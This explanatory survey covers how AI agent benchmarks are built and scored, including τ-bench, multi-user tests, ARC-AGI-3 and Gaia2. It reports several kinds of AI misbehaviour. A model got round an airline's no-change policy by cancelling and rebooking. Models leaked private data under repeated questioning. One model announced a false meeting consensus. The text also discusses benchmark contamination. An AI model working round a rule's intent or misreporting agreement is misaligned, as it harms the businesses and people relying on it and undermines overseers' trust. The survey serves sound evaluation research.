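The best-known test of how agents handle unclear goals is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched in June 2024. One language model plays a customer and another works as the agent. The customer model has private instructions about what the customer wants, such as a different flight, and reveals them during the conversation. The agent can use tools to read and change the company's records, but it must follow a written policy. The airline's policy, for example, forbids changes to basic economy bookings.

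At the end, a program compares the records with the state the task's author marked as correct and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training such agents, notes that the benchmark's designers wrote each one to have a single correct outcome. Evaluators often repeat the tasks and report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts.

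The customer and the airline both have a stake in these tasks and often want different things, but the policy settles the conflict in advance. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the policy is right by construction, so any departure from it is an error. The agent's goal is therefore clear once it knows what the customer wants.

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), Sierra added a simulated customer who can also act. In its technical-support test, the customer has 30 tools for checking and changing the settings of a mock phone. The agent can switch on roaming in the company's records, but it has to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode. An agent arranging an office move would have the same problem if it could book a van but needed an employee to disconnect the printers.

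A program combines faults from 15 groups to build 2,285 support tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The agent passes if the phone works at the end, regardless of the steps it took. To measure how much difficulty the customer adds, Barres and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent controlled the phone itself. Success rates were 18 percentage points lower for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for its o4-mini when they had to guide a customer instead.

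The best of the four models in that study solved about half of the support tasks. Current models do far better. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated the benchmark into Japanese, repaired faulty tasks and tested recent models:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Technical support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
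| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% |

Technical support was the hardest of the three areas for GPT-4.1 in 2025, but it is now the easiest for most of these models. At least the top two now score too high in this area for it to measure further improvement.

A clear request can still be hard to fulfil if the rules are hard to find. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* adds a banking test, described in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), in which the bank's policies are spread over 698 documents. Some of the tools the agent needs appear only in those documents. At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. Giving models the exact documents they needed raised the best result to only 40%, so finding the rules was not the only obstacle. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists a top score of 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max.

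### Does the agent ask?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place interpreting an underspecified goal at GC.5, the top of their scale. To interpret such a goal, an agent often has to ask about it. The obvious test is to remove some information from a complete task and see whether the agent asks for it, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did with software tasks in 2025.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a much larger job. An agent must build a customer-service agent for a simulated business from its handbooks, emails and spreadsheets. In some tasks, 20 to 25 of the requirements are missing from these records, and only a simulated client can supply them. The model playing the client may discuss no other facts, so the evaluators can tell exactly which requirements each question uncovered. They then test the finished customer-service agent on simulated customers and score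 how many it serves correctly.

Agents that never asked the client anything scored 0.16 on average, while those that asked at least four questions scored 0.50. Most agents hardly asked, and talking to the client made up 0.3% of all tool calls. One agent wrote its open questions in a planning file and never sent them. Another searched the records three times for a missing memo, decided that the gap was part of the task, and delivered a product without the memo's rule. The client would have given it the figure, $2,500, if it had asked.

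Shi and colleagues saw agents ask questions only after running into a visible problem, such as two records that contradicted each other or a reference to a missing document. In the office move, nothing in "please sort out the move" contradicts the date on the lease, so an agent that waits for a contradiction will never ask when the company has to be out.

The gap between 0.16 and 0.50 probably overstates the benefit of asking. The agents chose whether to ask, and the ones that did may have been more careful in other ways. An experiment that made a random half of them ask would give a better estimate.

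An agent can also fail by asking too many questions. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that asks for clarification at "strategically appropriate times", which depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of guessing the wrong moving date, and a wrong date would waste ten hours of work. Guessing would waste two hours on average, so the agent should ask if the question takes two minutes. If it has the same chance of choosing the wrong colour for the box labels, and changing them takes five minutes, guessing would waste only one minute on average. That is less time than asking would take, so the agent should just pick a colour.

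τ^τ-bench doesn't test this judgement. Its score includes a penalty for products that cost too much to run but none for questions, so an agent could ask the client about everything without losing a point. A better test would mix incomplete tasks with complete versions of the same tasks and charge a small price for each question. An agent that asked indiscriminately would then lose points on the complete ones. For now there is decent evidence that agents often ask too little, and very little evidence about how often they ask too much.

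### When the information is spread among colleagues

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated software company on 175 tasks, including coding, project management and finance. The agent can use the company's internal websites and message its colleagues, each of which is a language model with a name, a role and a list of projects. The instructions are meant to be clear enough that a person could do the task without going back to whoever set it, though they might have to consult someone else. In one finance task, for example, the agent has to find the right finance director and ask about ambiguous points.

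Each task has several checkpoints worth a number of points, and some of them check whether the agent contacted the right colleague. The score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns six points out of eight scores 0.375, and one that earns all eight scores 1. The best agent in the paper used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. It completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% on average, which implies it earned about 48% of the available points.

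These results are too old to show what current agents can do. They also don't separate communication from the other skills the tasks require, so an agent may fail a task for reasons unrelated to how it communicates with colleagues.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how agents gather information from people. In the test, 26 models arranged meetings between simulated people. Each person knows only their own availability and may not reveal all of it at once. The agent succeeds if it finds any time that suits everyone who has to attend, without assuming that anyone is free.

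The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time, with 85.2% when people gave their full availability and 75.0% when they gave only part of it. Some weaker models settled on a time before they had heard from everyone, and Llama-3-70B once announced a consensus even though one person had said they couldn't come. Success rates also fell as groups got larger.

This test is difficult because the agent has to notice who hasn't answered yet and go back to them, not because anyone has to give up something important. An agent would need to do the same with the IT team and the landlord.

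### When people want incompatible things

Yang and colleagues also tested conflicting instructions. In one example, a chief executive tells the agent to stop developing new models and draft an announcement, while an engineer wants development to continue and asks for progress updates on a personal blog. Each user has a level of authority, and when two instructions conflict, the one from the user with more authority takes precedence. The agent also has to consider the company's overall aims.

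The score for choosing instructions is called F₁:

F₁ = 2 × (valid instructions accepted) / (all instructions accepted + all valid instructions)

The score falls if an agent obeys the wrong person or ignores a valid instruction. Suppose the staff send eight instructions about the office move and five are valid. An agent that accepts those five and one other scores 2 × 5 / (6 + 5), or 0.91. If it accepts four of the valid ones and nothing else, it scores 0.89.

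A third scenario tests whether the agent protects private information, such as a salary database that the head of human resources may see but an engineer may not. Some users lie about their authority. These are the results for four of the stronger models, out of 100:

| Model | Choosing instructions | Withholding private information | Helping authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
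| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but less secure. Its score for withholding information fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, a drop that would not have shown up in a short test.

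Choosing between instructions looks nearly solved for the best models, though progress has been erratic. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4. Carrying out the chosen instructions was also harder when people disagreed, with GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falling from 94.2% for compatible instructions to 86.8% for conflicting ones.

But the hardest part of a real disagreement, deciding how much each person's interests count, is missing. Yang and colleagues describe the general problem as choosing the action a that maximizes Σ wᵢUᵢ(a) within the rules, where Uᵢ is how good the action is for person i and wᵢ is how much that person's interests count. If moving on Friday is worth 8 to sales and 3 to finance, and moving on Monday is worth 2 to sales and 7 to finance, then Friday wins 11 to 9 with equal weights. If finance counts double, Monday wins 16 to 14.

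In this benchmark, the evaluators have already chosen how to weigh people's preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they test whether agents comply with explicit rules about priority, and leave more general ways of weighing preferences to future work. A score of 97 for choosing instructions is therefore good evidence that an agent can follow a chain of command, but hardly any evidence that it could find a fair compromise between two department heads of equal rank.

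Counting the people involved doesn't show how hard such a compromise would be. With 20 possible floor plans for the new office, 18 suit everyone if 50 employees all dislike the same two, but none do if two department heads each accept ten and their lists don't overlap. A benchmark that reports only "multiple stakeholders" could contain either case. The share of plans that everyone accepts is a better measure of conflict than the number of stakeholders, though it ignores how strongly people feel.

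Other recent work covers only part of the gap, and there is little evidence on how agents handle open disagreement. *ClashBench* (2026) has 268 cases in which the agent's task needs a resource that another task is already using. If the lift can take ten loads an hour, another tenant is using it for seven and the move needs five, the agent has a conflict with someone who isn't in the conversation. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises earlier simulated companies, including TheAgentCompany, for lacking the differing views that real employees have. Shi and colleagues leave clients who disagree with each other to future work.

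### The need for a right answer

Automatic scoring requires a clear definition of success, and even a written policy can leave this unclear. In a test described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, simulated customers asked to change basic economy flights. The airline's policy forbade modifications, so the correct response in the answer key was to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead cancelled the booking and made a new one, or upgraded the passenger to a class that allowed changes and then changed the flight. Both solutions were scored as failures, although they helped the customer and obeyed the letter of the policy.

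Whether they should count is debatable. The airline presumably didn't want its staff to get around the rule, but its policy didn't forbid this. In effect the airline was a second party whose wishes were unclear, and the test gave the agent no way to ask about them. When Anthropic reworded the policy to forbid modifications by any route, the behaviour stopped. The model scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks and 87.8% on a version in which Anthropic had corrected this and other faults.

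Many of the other faults were plain mistakes. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid after several rounds of repairs. In some, the customer had several payment cards and no stated preference, so the agent had to guess which one the answer key used. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of its attempts at six faulty airline tasks, and 77.8% after the team repaired and translated them.

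They also found a scoring error in τ-bench. The benchmark treated an empty reply as a technical fault, retried up to three times and then left the attempt out of the results. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that often gave empty replies, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks this way, but 28.7% once empty replies counted as failures. The correction made little difference to the strongest models.

When a goal has several acceptable outcomes, a well-designed check can accept any of them. The meeting test accepts any time that suits everyone, and an office-move test could accept any floor plan that meets the stated needs. Tasks with no outcome that everyone accepts are harder to score. *Navigating Epistemic Parity* covers a related case where a user's remembered preferences conflict with a written procedure and neither has priority. Because there is no correct answer, it measures which source the agent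 tends to favour. For the two department heads, an evaluator could instead check whether the agent told both about the conflict and referred the decision to someone entitled to make it.

### How lifelike are the simulated people?

Simulated people make mistakes that real ones wouldn't. Barres and colleagues had annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The customer made at least one error in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the technical support ones. Most errors were harmless, but they made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. Errors were less common in technical support because the mock phone limits what the customer can do and report.

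These errors matter more as agents improve, since they make up a larger share of the remaining failures. GLM-5.2 failed 63 of its 342 attempts at the Japanese retail tasks. A language model that reviewed the failures attributed 36 of them to the simulated customer and only 23 to the agent. Leaving out those 36 attempts would raise the agent's success rate from 82% to 91%. The model that plays the customer follows its instructions less reliably in Japanese than in English, so the problem is probably smaller in the original benchmark.

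Simulated people may also be too easy to deal with. A language model will usually answer an agent's tenth question as politely as its first, whereas a busy office manager might stop replying. The model also works from written instructions, so it is less likely to change what it asks for halfway through. This would make agents look better than they are, but the evidence is mixed. Barres and colleagues gave some simulated customers the personality of either a patient office administrator or an anxious retired librarian who struggles with technology. Agents did better with the administrator, as expected. But they did no better with customers who had no personality than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse.

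Researchers have mostly checked whether simulated people follow their instructions and seem plausible. In the study by Yang and colleagues, human raters gave a sample of the scenarios an average of 4.18 out of 5 for plausibility. This rating doesn't show that an agent would succeed as often with real people, and in the same study, success at arranging meetings depended on which model played the participants.

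Sierra has started to make its simulated customers less cooperative. In the voice version of τ³-bench, callers interrupt, and evaluators can adjust the callers' patience. The three voice systems Sierra tested completed 31 to 51% of the tasks under ideal conditions, and 26 to 38% with interruptions, accents, background noise and poor connections. Because Sierra changed all of these at once, the drop doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the callers' impatience.

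## How is the response to new and unexpected situations measured?

Evaluators use the word "novel" for several different situations. An agent that books business trips could meet any of these:

- It gets a task that is missing from its training data. Nobody has ever written about taking two accountants and a cello from Leeds to Graz, although the data contain thousands of similar trips.
- It gets a kind of task it has never met. A small ferry company has a booking system with unlabelled buttons, and the agent has to find out what they do.
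- Something unexpected happens during a familiar task. Another customer takes the last seat while the agent is comparing prices.

An agent that handles one kind of new situation may fail at another, so each kind needs its own test. To test an agent on something absent from its training data, evaluators need to know what the data contains. To test it on an unfamiliar kind of task, they have to judge how much that task resembles others. To test how it responds to unexpected events, they have to change its surroundings while it works.

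### Has the model seen the answer?

Evaluators call a test contaminated if its tasks or answers are in the model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. Contamination happens easily because developers train models on much of the public internet, where people post test questions and discuss the solutions.

The simplest way to keep test tasks new to a model is to keep them private. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, and the newest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 25 of the games are public and 110 are private. The foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models. The developer's servers have to receive these games, which carries a small risk of leaks, so only a few partners can see the other 55.

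Keeping test tasks private doesn't help much if they closely resemble public ones. A developer could ask a model to invent more puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms are correct, train the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeat this millions of times. The model would never have seen a private puzzle, but it would have practised on puzzles similar to nearly all of them.

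The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it. Both tests use grids of coloured cells, which the models receive as numbers. The foundation's instructions don't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stands for which colour. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code in its reasoning, writing of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This is good evidence that its training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

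Evaluators can also use tasks that are newer than the model. A model whose training data end in March can't have memorised a bug report from April. However, the bug may be nearly identical to one that another project fixed years ago, and an agent with web access might find the answer during the test. The tasks may also no longer be new to the next model if its developer trains it on newer data. Evaluators then have to write new ones, which makes it harder to tell whether a higher score means a better model or an easier test.

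Evaluators can also alter known tasks, for instance by changing the names and numbers. If an agent solves 80% of the originals and 60% of the altered versions, memory probably explains some of the gap. The altered versions might also be harder, so people should attempt both sets to compare their difficulty. Equal scores don't rule out contamination, since a model may have learned a method from the published solution that also works with other numbers. Such a model would probably still be useful to an employer, but its scores aren't evidence that it could have found the method itself.

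### Chollet's argument

A test with no contamination may still measure only how much practice a developer gave a program. The AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued this in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Developers can raise a program's skill at one task by giving it more practice or building in more knowledge, but skill gained in either way doesn't show how well the program would do at a different task. For example, AlphaGo became superhuman at Go after playing far more games than a person could in a lifetime, but it can't play draughts.

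Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people with the same background learn a card game, and one plays well after five hands while the other needs 500. They end up equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. A fair comparison must account for what each learner already knew, how much experience each had, and how different the new task is from earlier ones.

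This is a good account of what a test of new kinds of task should measure, but learning efficiency matters less for common work. If an agent can process invoices, a company may not care that it needed a million practice invoices to learn how. Efficiency matters more for the ferry company's booking system, because nobody will collect a million examples of that.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 applies Chollet's idea to agents. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The only instruction is that this is a game and the goal is to win. In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a bucket and another pours paint. The player has to discover that the bucket must be in the right position to reproduce a small picture shown in the corner.

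The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go", and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also avoided copying existing games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

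An agent's score for a level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions it needs to finish the level and h is the number the typical successful person needs. The score is capped slightly above human performance. If people need 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%. The foundation stops an agent at five times the human number of actions, where it would score only 4%. Time spent thinking doesn't count as an action.

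Later levels count for more because the first ones mainly introduce the game. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five levels but always needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%, although it arguably learned more about the game. A middling score could therefore come from a slow agent or from one that gets stuck.

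### Results on ARC-AGI-3

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows how much has changed since then:

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
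| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Scores on the older puzzles are a poor predictor of scores on the games. GPT-5.6 came within four points of GPT-6.2 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but was 92 points behind on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Part of that gap comes from the scaffold. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its notes. OpenAI ran it with two general settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. In the paint game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings, according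 to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

ARC Prize now publishes results for both kinds of setup. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's score of 100% also depended on those features.

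Chollet accepts settings available to every customer but not scaffolds designed for the test. This distinction seems sensible. One scaffold, which researchers built after seeing three of the games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the model still scored 0% with it on a different game. Much of the skill in that scaffold came from its designers, whereas remembering its own reasoning helps a model with almost any task.

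With its memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. People's advantage may have come partly from the format. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as it could with short strings of text instead of grids, and people no longer needed fewer steps than AI. The copies weren't exact, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

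An agent that uses actions efficiently can still be expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game plus $5 for each one they completed.

In May 2026 the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models kept mistaking new games for Tetris, Breakout or other classics, then wasted actions following the wrong rules. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 quickly learned what each of the two keys did but never combined the two facts.

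It is hard to tell whether later models got better at learning or had more relevant practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though Witness can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

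The foundation gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on similar tasks should help less than it did on ARC-AGI-2. A score near 100% with fewer actions than people take is therefore strong evidence that the best models can learn small, unfamiliar games. It is weaker evidence about the ferry company because, as ARC Prize notes, the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

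### Surprises in the middle of a task

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Meta in which events continue while the agent thinks, unlike ARC-AGI-3, where nothing changes until the player acts. The test simulates a smartphone with 101 tools and 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. If the agent takes two minutes to decide on its next step, the clock moves forward two minutes, and a friend's message may arrive in the meantime.

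Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios in seven categories. People wrote 800 of them for the first five categories, and the other two each reuse 160 of those scenarios under harder conditions.

| Category | What the agent has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger |
| Search | Combine information from several places | Find the city where most of the user's friends live |
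| Ambiguity | Notice that a request is unclear or impossible, and ask | Schedule yoga at 6 pm every day for six days |
| Adaptability | Change the plan after an event | Update a property viewing if a friend suggests another time |
| Time | Act at the right moment | Order a taxi if colleagues don't reply within three minutes |
| Noise | Cope with tool errors and irrelevant events | An adaptability task with random failures |
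| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents | A search task in which an agent controls each app |

A program checks every change the agent makes against an answer key, but the agent can look things up freely. The program's verdicts agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone.

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. The extra reasoning helps with searches but takes time, which can make an agent miss a three-minute deadline. Kimi K2 was the best open model at 21%, and no model led in every category. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform, but agents still face the conflict between thinking longer and acting on time.

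Some of the surprises are mild. In the property example, the user warns the agent that the friend may suggest another time and explains what to do if she does. The agent has to notice the message, but it doesn't have to work out that its plan has failed. The noise category comes closer to a real surprise, since the user doesn't tell the agent that its tools may stop working.

*DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automatically adds unexpected events to existing tasks. For example, a simulated guest books a hotel room just after the agent confirms that it is free. The agent is told about some events but notices others only if it checks again. The unannounced events are a better test of whether an agent keeps its information up to date.

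A surprise can also change the right answer, so the scoring program has to change too. If the user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the program has to check for the new time. If the room becomes unavailable, the meeting still has to start at the original time, because the user hasn't agreed to move it. Yang and colleagues test the revised program on a solution that ignores the event, which it should reject, and on one that adapts to the event, which it should accept.

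Each altered task has an unaltered original, so evaluators can measure the effect of the surprise directly. If an agent completes 80% of the originals and 55% of the altered versions, the surprises lowered its score by 25 percentage points. Evaluators can't separate this loss from ordinary mistakes using only an overall score on a test like Gaia2.

The main use of DynaWeave so far is training. Yang and colleagues trained small Qwen3.5 models on 2,095 successful runs from tasks with surprises. The smallest model's completion rate on CostBench, a separate test in which tools fail or change price, rose from 3% to 70%. Agents can evidently be trained to handle surprises, and the training carries over to some tests they haven't seen. But training also makes the events less surprising, so a high score afterwards may not show how an agent would react to something its developers never thought of.

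### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved research problems offer the best protection against memorised answers, since no answer is known yet. *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a benchmark that Epoch AI has built from such problems. Mathematicians grade each problem by its significance, and Epoch AI has a program that can check any proposed solution. One problem asks for a table of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1 and −1, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Finding such a table is extremely hard, although a computer can check one quickly.

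In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number roughly 234, or about 6% of the problems it was given. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* notes that OpenAI hasn't published which problems the model failed to solve. That list could help evaluators see whether the failures have anything in common.

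The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with Claude and released it on 20 November. A week earlier, forecasters expected a proof around 2035, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude can't have memorised the proof, and a computer has checked every step. But it is a joint result. Alpöge chose which two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and Claude then supplied dozens of further ideas and overtook Alpöge near the end.

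This result was one of many, so a lucky choice of problem is a less likely explanation for it. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI alone, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching, made up only 21% of OpenAI's October release, and most of the other results were general proofs.

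A problem listed as open can already have a known answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of Paul Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier without the list's keepers knowing. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes a dispute over OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. An academic suggested that the solution may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

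The proofs show that AI can find new solutions, but proving theorems isn't a new kind of task for it. Its training data contain a lot of mathematics, and a program can check exactly whether a proof is right. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in April 2026 that reasoning models do well wherever they have both advantages. The mathematical results since then go far beyond what most people expected, but they fit that description. The new proof of the Riemann hypothesis is derived from a method that mathematicians had already used on a simpler version of the problem.

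These problems also have unusually clear goals. The Riemann hypothesis is precisely stated and didn't change while Claude worked on it, and a failed attempt wasted only computing time. Where the goal was unclear, people usually clarified it first. For example, Erdős stated some of his questions ambiguously, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for the list.

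Volunteers' AI agents reported 2,616 solutions on the website Left to Solve within days of its launch in November. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, some were valid proofs of the wrong statement because someone had mistranslated the problem into the proof checker's language. An agent that noticed the mistake and asked about it would have been more useful, but that wouldn't have increased the number of reported solutions.

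### Measuring novelty when the training data are secret

A task is new only in relation to what a system has already learned, so evaluators can't calculate its novelty exactly without the training data, which most developers keep secret.

ARC-AGI-3 measured how novel each game is relative to the others, which is easier than measuring novelty relative to an agent's training data. Two games counted as too similar if one program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. For example, if the separate programs have 300 and 500 lines, a joint program of 400 lines means the games are too similar. In principle, the same idea could measure novelty relative to training data. An evaluator would ask how long a program for the task must be if it can use everything in the data without adding to its length. A task very similar to one in the data would need only a short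 program. But this length is a form of Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general, and the evaluator would still need the training data.

The atypicality scale of Zhou and colleagues estimates how likely a question is to have appeared in books or online, so evaluators don't need to see a developer's secret training data. This works reasonably well for public text, but it misses the millions of practice tasks that a developer may have generated privately.

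Evaluators can also look for signs that a model has been exposed to related material, such as Gemini's use of the ARC colour code or a gain on one benchmark that doesn't appear on similar ones. The absence of such signs doesn't rule out exposure.

An agent's response to a surprise in the middle of a task is easier to measure, because the evaluator controls when the surprise happens and can compare the same task with and without it. Contamination can still distort the comparison. If a model has memorised the solution to the original task, it will do unusually well without the surprise, and the drop in performance when the surprise is added will make it look worse at adapting than it is.

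Developers could help by letting an outside evaluator search their training data for the closest match to each test task. This would settle most questions about tasks like the cello trip. For new kinds of task, the evaluator would still have to decide what counts as close, such as whether a thousand practice games about pushing boxes make a game about pouring paint familiar.

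## How often does an agent succeed when it tries again?

An agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next try. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions soon diverge. Runs can differ even with the randomness turned off, because a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference early in a run can then lead to a different plan. One success therefore shows that an agent can do a task, but is weak evidence that it will succeed again.

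### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each make eight attempts at every task in a benchmark. One solves the same half of the tasks every time and never solves the rest. The other has a 50% chance of success on every attempt. Both average 50%, but a company could rely on the first agent for half its work and on the second for none of it.

Two measures tell them apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

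pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

Evaluators calculate both for each task and then average over the tasks.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic: solves every task half the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Mixed: always solves a third, never solves a third, has even odds on a third | 50% | 66.5% | 33.5% |

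The mixed agent resembles GPT-5. METR found that GPT-5's results on tasks close to its time horizon split into similar thirds. Nguyen and Fithian saw a similar tendency across METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports their finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either passed every time or failed every time. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

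"Always" here means every time in a handful of runs. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time will still pass six runs out of six 53% of the time, so GPT-5 would probably fail some of the tasks it "always" solved if it were run more times.

Evaluators need the results for each task to calculate pass^k, because the average success rate alone isn't enough. Raising 50% to the eighth power gives 0.4% for all three agents in the table, but this is right only for the erratic one. If an agent passes four out of six runs on a task, both runs succeed in six of the 15 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 6/15, or 40%. Squaring the success rate of 4/6 would give 44%, and this method overstates pass^2 on average.

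Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a correct result. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs should prefer the erratic agent, because eight attempts will almost certainly produce at least one valid proof, whereas the steady agent will fail on half of the problems however often it tries. The check also has to be accurate. If a checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the erratic agent keeps trying until an answer is accepted, about 9% of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many retries it gets.

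Pass^k is better for repeated work that nobody checks, such as customer service, so evaluators often report it for τ-bench.

### A constant chance of failing

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation. Perhaps an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in each minute of the task, counting the minutes a person would need. If q is the chance of getting through one such minute, the chance of getting through t minutes is qᵗ. At the 50% time horizon, T₅₀, this chance is one half, so q must be 2 to the power of −1/T₅₀. Substituting this into qᵗ gives

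chance of success = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. Statisticians call the risk per minute the hazard, so this is called the constant-hazard model.

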